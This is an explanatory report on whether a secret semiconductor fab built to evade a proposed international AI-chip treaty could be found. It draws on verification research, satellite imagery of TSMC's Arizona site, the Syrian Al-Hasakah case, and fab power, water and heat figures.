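# Could a secret chip factory be detected? Satellite imagery, utilities, emissions, procurement and human sources

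## What a chip fab is and what finding a hidden one involves

A semiconductor fabrication plant, or fab, is a factory that makes chips on silicon wafers. A few fabs owned by one Taiwanese firm, TSMC, make most of the processors that companies use to train and run large AI models. Because production is so concentrated, several groups of researchers have proposed that if governments ever agree to limit AI, they could check on one another by counting AI chips as they leave the factory. A government that wanted to cheat would then have a reason to build a secret fab whose chips would not be counted. The evidence on whether it could keep the fab secret, and for how long, comes from the signs of an ordinary fab that can be detected from outside and from the history of secret nuclear plants in Iran, Syria and North Korea, which other governments eventually found.

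### Inside a fab

A wafer enters the plant as a blank, polished disc, usually 300 millimetres across. Machines lay a thin film on it, coat the film with a light-sensitive resist, and project the pattern of one circuit layer onto the resist through a mask, a step called lithography. Other machines then etch away the exposed parts or drive charged atoms into the silicon, strip the resist, clean the surface and polish it flat, and the cycle starts again. An advanced processor needs dozens of patterned layers and many hundreds of steps, so a wafer spends months in the building. It leaves as a grid of identical rectangles called dies. Testers throw out the dies that fail, and the share that works is called the yield.

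Most of what makes a fab conspicuous follows from how small its patterns are. A speck of dust too small to see can ruin a chip, so the work happens in a cleanroom, a temperature-controlled hall where fans push filtered air through the ceiling day and night. The floor below, called the subfab, holds vacuum pumps, gas treatment and other support equipment. Wafers need rinsing between steps in water much purer than city water, so a fab runs its own purification plant. It also needs a lot of power, and the supply must be steady because a dip lasting a fraction of a second can stop the pumps and spoil every wafer in the chambers. Fluorinated gases such as CF4, C2F6 and NF3 etch the wafers and clean the chambers. Abatement equipment destroys most of the leftover gas before it reaches the exhaust stack, but some escapes.

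Technicians work in shifts to keep a fab's machines running, and process engineers spend months or years adjusting the production steps until the yield rises. Much of what they know comes from working in other fabs, and without such people a new plant can have all the right machines and still produce mostly scrap.

Chipmakers sort their processes by node, a label in nanometres that once measured a part of the transistor and now mostly marks a generation. In this report, leading-edge means the 5-nanometre class and below. These processes normally use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography. Mid-node means roughly 28 to 7 nanometres. Older deep ultraviolet machines can make these chips, though the smallest nodes require exposing the same layer several times. The difference matters to anyone planning a secret plant because only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, builds EUV machines, while chipmakers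 in many countries already own deep ultraviolet machines that they bought openly.

### Why a government would go looking

The fullest proposal for limits on AI chips is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California nonprofit that wants governments to halt the race towards superintelligence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would ban any AI training run above 10^24 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). To enforce the ban, the treaty would require every cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 processors, worth about $500,000 in 2025, to be kept at a declared and monitored site.

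Article VI of the draft extends monitoring to the factories that make the chips. The coalition's technical body would track each AI chip from fabrication through testing, packaging and assembly to its installation in a declared cluster, and production would stop at any plant where this tracking was impossible. Chips could move between member states with a presumption of approval, but each transfer of chipmaking equipment would need the consensus of the treaty's executive council, because a chip is useful for a few years and a fab can keep making chips for many. The article would also require the technical body to ensure that "unmonitored supply chains are not established", which means searching for undeclared fabs as well as inspecting declared ones.

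Scher and colleagues think searchers have the advantage because the AI chip supply chain is so concentrated that it would be "hard to clandestinely replicate". Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips, TSMC fabricates around 90 percent of the most advanced logic chips, two or three plants probably account for the 5-nanometre node on which most AI chips depend, and two or three companies dominate the special memory that the chips need. They add that China has an emerging domestic supply chain, a caveat that deserves more weight than they give it. Concentration is good evidence that a newcomer could not copy the chain unnoticed, but it is much weaker evidence about a state that has already copied part of it in the open and would need only one more plant of a kind it knows how to build.

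One proposed fallback, if monitoring fails, is a ban on all new AI chips. A ban would make declared fabs easier to police, but it would make a hidden fab more valuable, because its owner would have the only new chips.

The preamble to *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) commits its parties to support efforts to safeguard the production and trade of powerful AI hardware. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes inspections of semiconductor plants that would determine how many chips a plant makes and of what kind. Inspectors would need to know where the plant is first.

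Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, describes three ways a state could make chips secretly. It could under-report the output of a declared fab, install undeclared machines inside a declared fab, or build an undeclared fab. Instruments on the machines, checks of the floor plan and guards at the exits would deal with the first two but not the third. Nuclear inspectors had a similar problem. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) designed its early safeguards around declared facilities and, as Baker recounts, repeatedly missed undeclared ones; Iraq came close to a bomb despite inspections. Governments negotiated the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors much wider access to suspicious places, only after these failures.

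### A small plant and a large one

Two hypothetical plants help show how big a hidden fab would have to be to matter. The small one begins processing 5,000 wafers a month, which is tiny by commercial standards, and the large one 50,000.

A large AI processor has a die of about 800 square millimetres; the H100's measures 814. A 300-millimetre wafer has the area of 87 such dies, but more than 20 are lost at the curved edge, leaving about 60 whole ones. Yield is harder to estimate. In the simplest model, which assumes random defects, the share of good dies is e^(−A×D), where A is the area of the die in square centimetres and D is the number of fatal defects per square centimetre. For a die this large, a 50 percent yield needs a defect density of about 0.085, which requires a well-run production line. At 0.2, the yield falls to about 20 percent. Manufacturers do better than the formula because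 they can switch off the damaged parts of a die and sell it with the rest working.

| | Small plant | Large plant |
|---|---|---|
| Wafer starts per month | 5,000 | 50,000 |
| Wafers per year | 60,000 | 600,000 |
| Whole dies per year, at 60 per wafer | 3.6 million | 36 million |
| Working dies per year at 50% yield | 1.8 million | 18 million |
| Working dies per year at 20% yield | 0.7 million | 7.2 million |

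Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, put the world's stock of high-performance AI chips in the low millions. The stock has grown a great deal since, but a plant that could have made a good part of that earlier total in one year would be a significant violation.

The MIRI threshold gives a sharper test. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s running at half their peak speed would need two years to reach the prohibited 10^24 operations, or about 11,700 H100-days. The small plant at 50 percent yield makes some 4,900 dies a day. If each were as good as an H100, one day's output could reach 10^24 operations in two and a half days. A mid-node plant would make slower chips, perhaps with a worse yield. If its chips ran at a quarter of the speed and only 20 percent of them worked, one day's output would still reach the limit in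 under a month. This assumes that the chips work together efficiently, which takes networking equipment and skill, and the most capable models need far more than 10^24 operations. Even so, a plant making far fewer than 5,000 wafers a month should worry a treaty body. A fab a tenth that size could make 180,000 dies a year at 50 percent yield.

Counting processor dies alone makes cheating look easier than it is, because an AI processor also needs stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and a separate packaging line to join the two. If each processor used the H100's arrangement of five working stacks with eight layers of memory each, the small plant's 1.8 million processors a year would need 72 million memory dies. At very roughly 600 dies to a wafer, that is about 10,000 wafers a month before any losses, so the hidden memory plant would have to be twice the size of the hidden processor plant.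 The owner could avoid building one by stockpiling memory before the treaty began, diverting it from a declared factory, or settling for ordinary memory and slower chips. But a stockpile would run out, and inspectors at the declared factory could detect the diversion. For this reason, Article VI names memory, testing and packaging alongside the processor fab.

### Channels and stages

An intelligence channel is one way of learning about a site. States watch each other's territory with satellites and other remote sensors, which arms-control treaties call national technical means. Visible-light images can show a fab under construction, infrared images show heat, and Scher and Thiergart add geophysical methods that detect underground digging. Analysts can study the power grid for unexplained loads. Agencies intercept communications and break into networks. They also follow money and purchases,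 which for a fab means asking the suppliers of machines and materials where their products went. Human sources include spies, whistleblowers and what Baker calls "loose-lipped accomplices". Some information is public, for instance in local newspapers.

Air sampling, unlike the other methods, is harder to use for finding a secret fab than a secret enrichment plant. Enrichment plants release uranium particles that reveal what happened inside, and Baker sees no obvious equivalent for AI. Fabs do leak process gases, but any legal fabs nearby leak them too, which makes a secret one hard to single out.

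National intelligence agencies have supplied most of the leads on hidden nuclear facilities. Baker counts four states in which the IAEA investigated what turned out to be undeclared nuclear facilities. In Syria, North Korea and Iran, the IAEA started mainly or entirely from intelligence tips. In Iraq, it was acting under special powers after the Gulf War. Its ordinary procedures were not the first to find the facilities in any of the four states. A treaty body for chips would probably depend on American and Chinese intelligence in the same way, which is a drawback. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, count national intelligence as one of six layers of verification, but they rate its effectiveness as unclear and note that third parties find it hard to check. They rate satellite images and open sources lower still, among the less robust supplements.

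Finding a hidden fab has three stages: detection (noticing the site), identification (recognising it as a fab) and attribution (establishing who runs it and what it makes). A large new building with its own substation is easy to detect, but an industrial country has thousands of them, so for satellites the main obstacle is often identification. The order can also reverse. For example, shipping records may show that somebody bought enough etching machines for a fab before anyone knows where the machines are.

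A fab stands in one place on one state's territory, which usually settles who is responsible for it. It is harder to establish what the fab makes, because some of the same processes that produce AI processors also produce phone chips. Scher and colleagues point out that the finished chips are easy to tell apart by their memory capacity and their circuits for matrix multiplication, but that helps only someone who can get hold of one. Baker considers remote evidence in general to be suggestive but usually not decisive, since an image can have an innocent explanation and a leaked document may be fake. This uncertainty is why there is interest in challenge inspections, which let inspectors visit nearly any location in a country.

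### What researchers have written about finding fabs

Verification researchers have given more thought to secret data centres than to secret fabs, although the gap varies between papers and Baker's has almost none. He lists three measures against an undeclared fab (satellites and other national technical means, monitoring of suppliers' sales, and challenge inspections) and four against an undeclared data centre, and describes each in a line or two.

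Scher and colleagues give a rough scale of how hard it is to find hidden data centres. Sites with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents are hard to hide, intelligence services can probably find those of around 10,000, the prospects at 1,000 are unclear, and below 100 the search may become quite difficult. They give no such scale for chip production, and judge only that the supply chain would be hard to copy in secret. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues expect unilateral methods to reveal the broad outline of a rival's investments in computing or power, which is much less specific than a factory's location.

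Scher and Thiergart devote a section to why data centres might escape notice. A cluster of 5,000 H100s draws about 6 megawatts, as much as some 5,500 American homes, and about 500 data centres worldwide already exceed 10 megawatts. A state could therefore scatter several such clusters among them and train AI models across all of them. Scher and Thiergart cover unregistered fabs in one short table entry. They rate the feasibility of finding these fabs through general intelligence gathering as "High", within a year, because a covert supply chain looks very difficult to build and whistleblower programmes may be enough. They say they have low confidence in most of these ratings.

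The thin treatment of fabs matters because Scher and Thiergart base their advice on it. They advise governments to track chips from the factory onwards because they doubt that anyone can reliably find hidden data centres, and they count fewer than 20 fabs that matter for AI chips. Chips from a fab that nobody knew about would never enter the tracking system, and governments would have to search for scattered data centres instead, which Scher and Thiergart consider too easy to hide.

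## What satellites see when a known fab is built

Commercial satellites have been able to observe fab construction in many countries. One of the best documented examples is TSMC's plant in Phoenix, Arizona, because the American government is subsidising its machines and had to review the site's environmental effects before it could pay. Company and government records give dates for each stage of the work, so we can reconstruct what an analyst could have learned from satellite images alone, and how early.

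### The Arizona site

TSMC announced its Arizona plant in May 2020 and bought the land that December. According to the *Draft Environmental Assessment for TSMC Arizona* (2024) from NIST, the standards agency that runs the subsidy programme, the site covers 1,129 acres (about 4.6 square kilometres) and had been undeveloped desert. The surrounding land was also empty, and even in 2024 the nearest homes were 2.5 kilometres away. The site was very easy for image analysts to monitor because the skies were clear, the ground was bare and nothing nearby could be confused with a factory.

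Construction of the first fab began in April 2021 according to NIST, in March according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC Completes Construction of 5nm Fab 21 in Arizona*, and in June according to Evertiq's *TSMC's making progress in Arizona fab* (2022). "Breaking ground" has no fixed meaning, so a series of dated images is a better guide than any of these dates. Amateurs could easily follow the work. One reader commenting on Pires's *TSMC's Arizona Fab Construction Emerges at Breakneck Speed* complained that its December 2021 pictures were out of date because Google Maps already had newer satellite images, and mentioned a newspaper picture from June 2022, when 38 cranes were at work. The last steel beam went up in July 2022, fifteen months after NIST's starting date.

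TSMC began building its second Arizona fab in February 2022, according to NIST, but did not announce its commitment to build it until that December. Anyone comparing images of the site could have noticed the new excavation up to ten months before the announcement, although they might have taken it for an extension of the first fab. The frame was complete in February 2024, and Greater Phoenix Economic Council's *TSMC Arizona achieves ‘topping’ milestone on second fab* (2024) adds that the frames of the auxiliary buildings, which supply the cleanroom's utilities, were finished the same month.

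Once a fab has a roof, most of the remaining work happens indoors. In mid-2022, TSMC expected to install the main chipmaking tools from early 2023 and start production in 2024, according to Arizona Technology Council's *Construction, hiring on schedule at Taiwan Semiconductor’s north Phoenix factory, company says*. A 2023 company statement, copied onto the chip-industry forum SemiWiki, confirms that tools were arriving, including EUV machines. But production slipped, and ASU News' *How the semiconductor boom and ASU are transforming Arizona’s economy* (2025) reports that the first fab began making 4-nanometre chips in 2025. Satellite images from those two years of fitting-out would have shown trucks, parked cars and some finishing work around the building.

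| | First fab | Second fab |
|---|---|---|
| Ground-breaking | April 2021 | February 2022 |
| Last steel beam | July 2022 | February 2024 |
| Start of production | 2025 | 2028 (expected) |
| Ground-breaking to production | About 4 years | About 6 years |

TSMC's Arizona building site was in view for four years. By comparison, data centres usually take 18 to 30 months from concept to commissioning, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*. The Arizona timeline probably overstates how much warning satellites would give of a hidden fab, because TSMC was building far from its home suppliers and missed its own schedule. A state repeating a design it already knew would be quicker.

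TSMC says each of its Arizona halls will have about twice the cleanroom area of a standard logic fab, according to In Business Phoenix's *TSMC Arizona Announces Plans for Third Leading-Edge Fab in Phoenix*. Halls of this class are typically hundreds of metres long, and anyone can measure their outer walls with the ruler tool in Google Earth. If TSMC sized the first hall for the 20,000 wafers a month that Evertiq reported as the plan, and if floor space grows in step with output, then the small plant of 5,000 wafers a month would need about half the cleanroom of a standard logic fab. It would need somewhat more in practice, because even a small plant needs at least one of every machine and some would stand idle. The building would still be large, but an ordinary industrial estate has many of similar size.

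### Resolution, repeat visits and radar

The resolution of a satellite image is the width of ground that one pixel covers. The Federation of American Scientists tested what different resolutions can show, using a data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. It used free images with 10-metre pixels from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites, and sharper ones from Google Earth. The site had two fenced construction yards by May 2024, five months before the developer, Khazna, announced the project. A Sentinel-2 image from the day before the announcement shows the outline of the perimeter and a dark line of disturbed earth. A sharper image a month later shows that the line was the start of a road.

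The images also showed that the company had exaggerated its progress. Khazna announced on 21 April 2025 that the steel structures were complete, but on 3 April the foundations were unfinished, and in August the steel was at best nearing completion. The Federation concludes that analysts can follow a project through a fixed sequence (site clearing, layout, foundations, steel, roofing, cladding, outdoor cooling and power equipment, commissioning) and estimate how far along it is. A fab goes through the same sequence, but with a much longer gap between the cladding and the first product.

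Ten-metre pixels are enough to notice a project of this kind. A hall 200 metres long and 100 wide covers 200 of them, and the bare earth around it covers many more. Recognising equipment takes pixels of about 50 centimetres, and the Federation gives prices for such images from roughly $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre. At $15, one image of the whole Arizona site would cost about $70, while covering China's 9.6 million square kilometres once would cost about $144 million. Analysts therefore look for changes in the coarse free images, then order sharp images of the places that changed. *A Guide to Satellite Imagery Analysis for the Nuclear Age* (Krawec, 2025) calls this tipping and cueing. Intelligence agencies own sharper satellites and do not pay these prices, but they too have a limited number of analysts to study the images.

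Frequent images help most while a building is open to the sky, because the part of a fab that most distinguishes it from a warehouse is below the cleanroom, and builders cover it within weeks or months. The cleanroom stands on a very stiff concrete floor, which keeps vibration away from the machines and has openings through which air returns to the subfab. A dense grid of columns holds up the floor, and an analyst with a sharp image from the right month can see it. With images taken twice a year, the analyst may see a cleared field and then a roof. Commercial satellites pass over much more often than that. Most satellites of the American companies Planet Labs and Maxar pass over any given place twice a day, and a third company, BlackSky, claims a pass every hour with 16 satellites, according to The Spokesman-Review.

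Radar satellites send out their own microwaves and record the echo, so they work at night and through cloud. This matters for a country like China, which put many of its nuclear weapons plants in or around the Sichuan basin, where low cloud usually hides the ground. Pabian (2015), in *Commercial Satellite Imagery as an Evolving Open-Source Verification Technology*, a report for the European Commission's research centre, compares radar and ordinary satellite images of a nuclear site. In the radar image, fences stand out more, metal roof edges and railings appear bright, and tall objects such as a ventilation stack cast long shadows. For a fab, radar would allow steady monitoring of cranes, steel and stacks in any weather. Radar images do not show colour and are harder to read, so they are better for confirming that construction is continuing than for identifying the type of factory. Infrared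 sensors could pick up the heat of a working plant.

### Telling a fab from other factories

Image analysts look for what Pabian calls signatures, features that one type of plant needs to work and that other types lack. For example, coal-fired and nuclear power stations both have a generator hall, a cooling system and a switchyard, but only the coal station needs piles of coal and conveyors to carry it to the boiler.

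A fab is recognisable by a combination of features rather than a single obvious one like a coal plant's coal pile, and the Arizona records mention most of them. NIST lists gas and hazardous-material stores, wastewater treatment and reclamation, air-emission controls, offices and utility lines, much of it shared between the fabs. AZ Big Media's *Here’s how TSMC Arizona is committing to environmental stewardship* adds a water-recycling centre and cooling towers. Large fabs also use so much nitrogen that a gas company often builds a separation plant next door. The plant has a tall column that distils air, and the column's shadow can be easier to recognise than the column itself.

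The table compares these features with four other kinds of plant. The resolutions for cooling towers and substations follow the Federation of American Scientists. The other entries are estimates based on equipment size and how each product is made, not results from a trial on real images.

| Feature of a fab | Resolution needed | Display factory | Battery plant | Pharmaceutical plant | Data centre |
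|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide hall with few or no windows | 10 m | Yes, often larger | Yes | Usually smaller | Yes |
| Stiff floor over a subfab | 50 cm, during construction only | Yes | No | Rarely | No |
| Central utility building | 50 cm | Yes | Yes | Yes | Sometimes |
| Gas-separation plant and tank yard | 1 m | Yes | Smaller | Smaller | No, fuel tanks at most |
| Chemical stores | 50 cm, hard to confirm | Yes | Yes, mainly solvents | Yes, mainly solvents | No |
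| Rows of exhaust stacks | 50 cm | Yes | Fewer | Yes, smaller | Only on generators |
| Wastewater treatment | 1 m | Yes | Small | Yes | Little or none |
| Cooling towers | 50 cm | Yes | Yes | Yes | Often |
| Large substation | 50 cm | Yes | Yes | Rarely | Yes |

Data centres are the easiest of the four to rule out if the images are sharp. A large one has long rows of backup generators and chillers along its walls, and it does not need process gases or acid. Battery plants need very dry air and a lot of solvent, but relatively little purified water. Pharmaceutical plants also need clean air and store chemicals, but they rarely use nearly as much electricity as a fab. The similarity matters more for smaller fabs, since one a tenth the size of the small plant might look much like a pharmaceutical factory.

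A display factory is hard to tell apart from a chip fab in satellite images. It makes screens by laying down and etching thin films on sheets of glass, using lithography, the same families of gases and a very large cleanroom, so nearly all its outdoor features match. A fab that makes legal chips has all the same outdoor features. China has many display factories and legal fabs. An analyst who finds an undeclared cleanroom complex with a tank yard and exhaust stacks has narrowed the possibilities to a handful, but still doesn't know whether anyone has broken a rule.

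All of this assumes that the equipment is outdoors and belongs to the building beside it. The Federation of American Scientists warns that neither is certain even for data centres, because operators in hot countries often put substations inside buildings, and a substation next to a hall may serve somebody else. Analysts identify the main building of Colossus, the AI company xAI's data centre in Memphis, by the turbines, substations and cooling equipment around it, and might not recognise the building on its own. The Federation doubts that analysts could find even the largest data centres from imagery without already knowing where they are, because the buildings are too generic.

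Automatic recognition would not change this soon. The Federation describes software that finds data centres in satellite images as mostly conceptual, because it would need many training images and would still have difficulty distinguishing data centres from other industrial buildings. A fab detector would have far fewer examples to learn from, and one trained on the few fabs that make AI chips would mostly learn what TSMC's buildings look like. No accuracy figure for fab detection is yet reliable enough for a treaty body to use, and even a small error rate would produce many false alarms in a large industrial country.

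### Node and output

An overhead image of a finished fab doesn't reveal its node, because mid-node and leading-edge fabs have the same kind of cleanroom, subfab, tank yard and stacks. The node depends on the machinery inside, above all on whether it includes EUV tools, which arrive in trucks like everything else. In April 2024, two months after the frame of its second Arizona fab was complete, TSMC added 2-nanometre chips to the 3-nanometre ones it had already promised to make there. NIST's later summary of the subsidy lists only 3-nanometre processes for that building, while ASU News lists 2-nanometre chips. Whichever is right, the frame was up before the plan was settled, so it did not determine the node.

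Output is nearly as hard to judge. NIST estimated that without the subsidy, TSMC might equip the first fab for only 50 to 70 percent of its planned wafer capacity. The building's exterior would have been the same either way. Floor area sets a loose upper limit on production. Newer processes put each wafer through more steps and need more machines for the same output, so an analyst who does not know the node cannot be sure of the limit.

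Outdoor equipment can narrow the range a little. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, counted the chillers and cooling towers at the Colossus data center and estimated its power at roughly 200 to 500 megawatts, against an expected 300. That range is wide, even though the site is very well documented and nearly all its power becomes heat. A fab's power use per wafer also varies with the node, so the same method would distinguish a large fab from a small one but probably not much more.

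### The cotton mill at Al-Hasakah

In 2006 a Kuwaiti newspaper reported that relatives of Syria's president were running a secret nuclear programme at Al-Hasakah, in north-east Syria. At the time, IAEA investigators were looking for an unknown customer of A.Q. Khan, the Pakistani engineer who sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. They searched satellite images and settled on the largest industrial complex in the city. *U.N. probes possible Syria-Pakistan nuclear ties*, an Associated Press report carried by CBS News, explains that they already had the plans of an enrichment plant Khan's network had designed for Libya, and that the Syrian complex matched them almost exactly. Both had a covered car park and a large hall with three smaller buildings in the same positions around it.

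The comparison drew on unusually complete Libyan plans, which showed even the position of the toilet-paper holders, according to an account quoted in Arms Control Wonk's *AP On Hasaka* (2011). The suspicion was also plausible because Israel had bombed a building in Syria in 2007 that the IAEA later judged very likely to be a reactor. The IAEA asked to visit Al-Hasakah, but Syria did not reply, and the question stayed open for more than two years.

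Once analysts suspected the site, harmless details began to look like evidence. Jeffrey Lewis, an arms-control researcher and founder of the blog Arms Control Wonk, was sceptical from the start. In the blog's *Hasaka Spinning Factory* (2011), he found photographs of spinning machines on the factory's website and saw nothing obviously wrong, but he wondered whether Syria had put the website up in a hurry after the Israeli raid. A few days later, in *Hasaka Spinning Factory Revisited* (2011), he took up a commenter's remark that no high-voltage lines led to the plant. Both a textile mill and an enrichment plant would have needed them, so their absence favoured neither explanation. Lewis nevertheless suggested that if the Syrians had buried the lines, this would be "an excellent sign of concealment and deception".

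In a dispatch printed in Arms Control Wonk's *Closing The File On Hasaka* (2011), the German journalist Paul-Anton Krüger describes how he settled the matter by calling the manufacturers whose names he could read on the machines in the website's photographs. One company's representative remembered installing equipment there in 2003 and seeing East German machines thrown out. Krüger then called the successor of the East German firm, whose chief executive, Jürgen Grobe, had supervised construction from 1981 to 1984. Before seeing the satellite image, Grobe correctly described the layout, including the three side buildings, which were warehouses for raw cotton, raw polyester and finished yarn.

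Lewis then found a May 1984 image from Landsat, the American government's civilian satellite programme, in which the factory is a faint blue box. Construction had been under way for nearly three years when Khan made his first documented approach to a foreign buyer, in January 1984. Although the Landsat image was blurred, its date was more useful in clearing the factory than the detail in sharper images.

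Even a visit might not have settled the matter. The Washington Institute suggested that inspectors measure the thickness of the concrete floor, which could show whether the building was designed for centrifuges. Hibbs (2011), in *Uranium Enrichment Program in Syria*, expected inspectors to find nothing whether or not the building had ever held centrifuges, because Syria would have scrubbed it clean if it had. He also noted that nobody had produced evidence that Syria was buying parts for an enrichment plant.

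Other misreadings followed the same pattern. Pabian recounts that a circular foundation near Shiraz, in Iran, resembled the early stages of a reactor at Arak but turned out to belong to a 30-storey hotel. A supposed reactor in Myanmar was a machine shop. Local knowledge or ground photographs resolved each case, often quickly. A suspected fab is more likely to be in a closed country, where it would be harder to rule out. Krüger succeeded because foreign firms had equipped the mill and their staff were free to talk. If a state's own companies had supplied the machines for a display factory, an outsider would have no such staff to ask.

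Lewis also suggested that the resemblance between the two sites may not have been an accident, because Khan's designers could have modelled the Libyan plant on an ordinary textile factory. If so, the investigators had correctly matched a disguised plant to the kind of building it imitated, which is a problem for anyone who relies on layouts to identify a site.

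## Power, water and waste heat of a working fab

A secret fab would need electricity and water every hour of the year and would have to get rid of its heat, even if the state gave it the layout of a textile factory, as Khan's designers may have done with their enrichment plant. Whether another government could find the fab from these flows depends on how large they are and how many ordinary factories have similar ones.

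### Electricity per wafer

TSMC publishes the most detailed figures. According to its *2025 Sustainability Report*, the company used 30,990 GWh of energy in 2025, about 93 percent of it purchased electricity. It used 34.7 kWh of electricity per mask layer on a 300-millimetre wafer. A mask layer is one circuit pattern and the film deposition, etching and cleaning that go with it. The per-layer figure also includes the electricity used by TSMC's research centre, spread over all the wafers.

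A wafer needs very roughly 40 layers at 28 nanometres, 60 at around 14 nanometres, and 80 or more at 7 nanometres and below, though the counts vary by chipmaker.

| Layers per wafer | Electricity per wafer | Small plant, average draw | Large plant, average draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1,390 kWh | 10 MW | 95 MW |
| 60 | 2,080 kWh | 14 MW | 143 MW |
| 80 | 2,780 kWh | 19 MW | 190 MW |

The middle row, about 2,000 kWh per wafer, is a reasonable working figure. TSMC's totals give a rough check. The company used about 25,550 GWh of electricity in 2024, and Alliance for Water Stewardship's *TSMC Advanced Fab 3 Taoyuan Certification Report* (2025) puts TSMC's capacity that year at more than 16 million 300-millimetre wafers or the equivalent. That is at most 1,600 kWh per wafer of capacity. The amount per wafer actually made must be higher, because production lines rarely run full. The average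 also includes many old, simple products.

Real fabs fit the bottom row best. Taiwan News reports that a fab TSMC planned for Kaohsiung would use about 1.8 billion kWh a year, or 205 MW on average, and that the chair of Taipower, Taiwan's state electricity company, said a fab uses about 200 MW. Neither figure comes with a wafer count, so they confirm the scale of a large modern fab's power use but not the amount per wafer.

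The largest complex in Taiwan is probably TSMC's Fab 18 in Tainan, which makes 5-nanometre and 3-nanometre chips. TSMC's *台積公司舉辦 3奈米量產暨擴廠典禮 締造先進製程重要里程碑* (2022), a press release for the start of 3-nanometre production, describes eight phases, each with 58,000 square metres of cleanroom. If every phase drew 200 MW, the site would use 1.6 GW, more than half of the electricity TSMC uses in Taiwan, so the true figure is probably lower. A national grid still has to plan years ahead for a site this large.

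For older processes, the best comparison is the carbon footprint TSMC calculates for each wafer, from raw materials to finished product. In 2025 a wafer from its 16- to 90-nanometre processes had a footprint of 860 kilograms of carbon dioxide equivalent. The footprint was roughly twice as large for a 7- to 10-nanometre wafer and more than three times as large for a 3-nanometre wafer. Taiwan's grid emits 0.474 kilograms per kWh, so the footprint of an older wafer corresponds to at most about 1,800 kWh of electricity. Materials and process gases cause a good part of that footprint, which suggests a figure nearer 1,000 kWh.

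However, using an older process would not make a secret AI-chip plant less conspicuous. If its chips ran at a quarter of the speed, the plant would need four times as many wafers for the same computing power. Even if each wafer took half the electricity, the plant would use twice as much in total.

The small plant would probably use more electricity per wafer than TSMC does, because fans and pumps run whether or not wafers are passing through. TSMC's water use shows the size of this effect. Several of its new sites, which were still qualifying their production lines in 2025, used about a fifth of its tap water while making few wafers. Without those sites, TSMC's water use per layer would have been 122.3 litres instead of 153.3. A secret plant with newly trained staff and half-idle machines could easily need 20 MW instead of the 14 MW in the table.

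### Where the power goes

The machines that process wafers use 46.1 percent of TSMC's electricity and the systems that support them use about 53.9 percent, according to press figures relayed by TrendForce (2025), a market research firm. The support systems include cleanroom fans, chillers, and equipment that purifies water, compresses air and treats waste gas. The chillers make cold water, which cools the machines and also cools and dries the outside air that replaces air drawn out through the exhaust stacks.

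Much of this equipment cannot be switched off. Electrically heated scrubbers, which destroy waste gases as they leave the machines, have to stay at 700 to 1,000 degrees Celsius, and until recently TSMC also kept its backup scrubbers hot. Letting 2,444 scrubber units go into sleep mode saved TSMC 85 GWh a year, which is a continuous load of nearly 10 MW, or two-thirds of the small plant's demand.

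EUV machines would add little to a fab's total power use. According to TrendForce, one machine draws about a megawatt while exposing 160 wafers an hour, and each wafer needs about twenty passes. That works out at 125 kWh per wafer, under 5 percent of the total for an 80-layer process. The small plant would need 100,000 passes a month, nearly the limit for one machine running nonstop, so in practice it would need two, drawing about 2 MW together. TSMC has since found a way to cut an EUV machine's instantaneous draw by 44 percent, which reduces its annual energy use by about 8 percent. Someone reading the fab's electricity meter would therefore struggle to tell whether it had EUV machines.

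### Following the heat

Almost all the electricity a fab uses leaves it as heat. Most large fabs remove this heat with cooling towers, which spray warm water into moving air so that some of the water evaporates and carries heat away.

Evaporating a kilogram of water at these temperatures takes about 2.4 megajoules. The small plant's 14 MW is 1.2 million megajoules a day, enough to evaporate at most about 500 tonnes of water. The large plant could evaporate at most about 5,000 tonnes a day. Actual evaporation would be lower because warm exhaust air and wastewater also carry away some of the heat.

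TSMC's water figures are consistent with a fab losing heat by evaporating water. In 2025 TSMC took in 153.3 litres of tap water per mask layer and discharged 117.8 litres of wastewater, a loss of at least 35 litres. The true loss is higher because TSMC also bought reclaimed water, which the tap-water figure leaves out. Heat from the 34.7 kWh used per layer could have evaporated up to 52 litres.

Most of the water a fab uses rinses wafers and scrubs exhaust gases, then leaves as wastewater. A smaller part evaporates.

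| At 60 layers per wafer | Small plant | Large plant |
|---|---|---|
| Tap water taken in per day | 1,500 tonnes | 15,000 tonnes |
| Wastewater discharged per day | 1,200 tonnes | 12,000 tonnes |
| Most that could evaporate per day | 500 tonnes | 5,000 tonnes |

The small plant uses as much water as the homes of 10,000 people, and the large one as much as the homes of 100,000, assuming 150 litres per person per day. TSMC's fabs in the Tainan science park, which include Fab 18 and two older sites, together use 120,000 tonnes a day, or 12.4 percent of the regional supply. The large plant would use about 1.5 percent of that supply and the small one about 0.15 percent.

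A fab uses more water per unit of electricity than a data centre. TSMC takes in about 4.4 litres of tap water per kWh and discharges about 3.4. A data centre uses water mainly for cooling. It cannot evaporate more than 1.5 litres per kWh, and flushing salts out of the cooling towers might bring its total to about 2. An analyst who found a ratio like TSMC's at an unidentified building could therefore rule out a data centre fairly confidently, but not a display factory, which also rinses large surfaces with pure water.

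A secret plant's managers could change the ratio by reusing more water. TSMC already recycled between 85 and 90 percent of its process water every year from 2021 to 2025, and it is building a plant in Arizona meant to leave almost no liquid waste. Such plants need extra energy and equipment, and they leave solid waste that has to be hauled away.

### Measuring heat from space

In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil and colleagues call infrared imaging "particularly promising" for finding hidden data centres. They argue that a large computing site would give off heat that is difficult to mask even when its buildings are out of sight. The same is true of a fab, but whether a satellite could detect that heat depends on the satellite and the surroundings.

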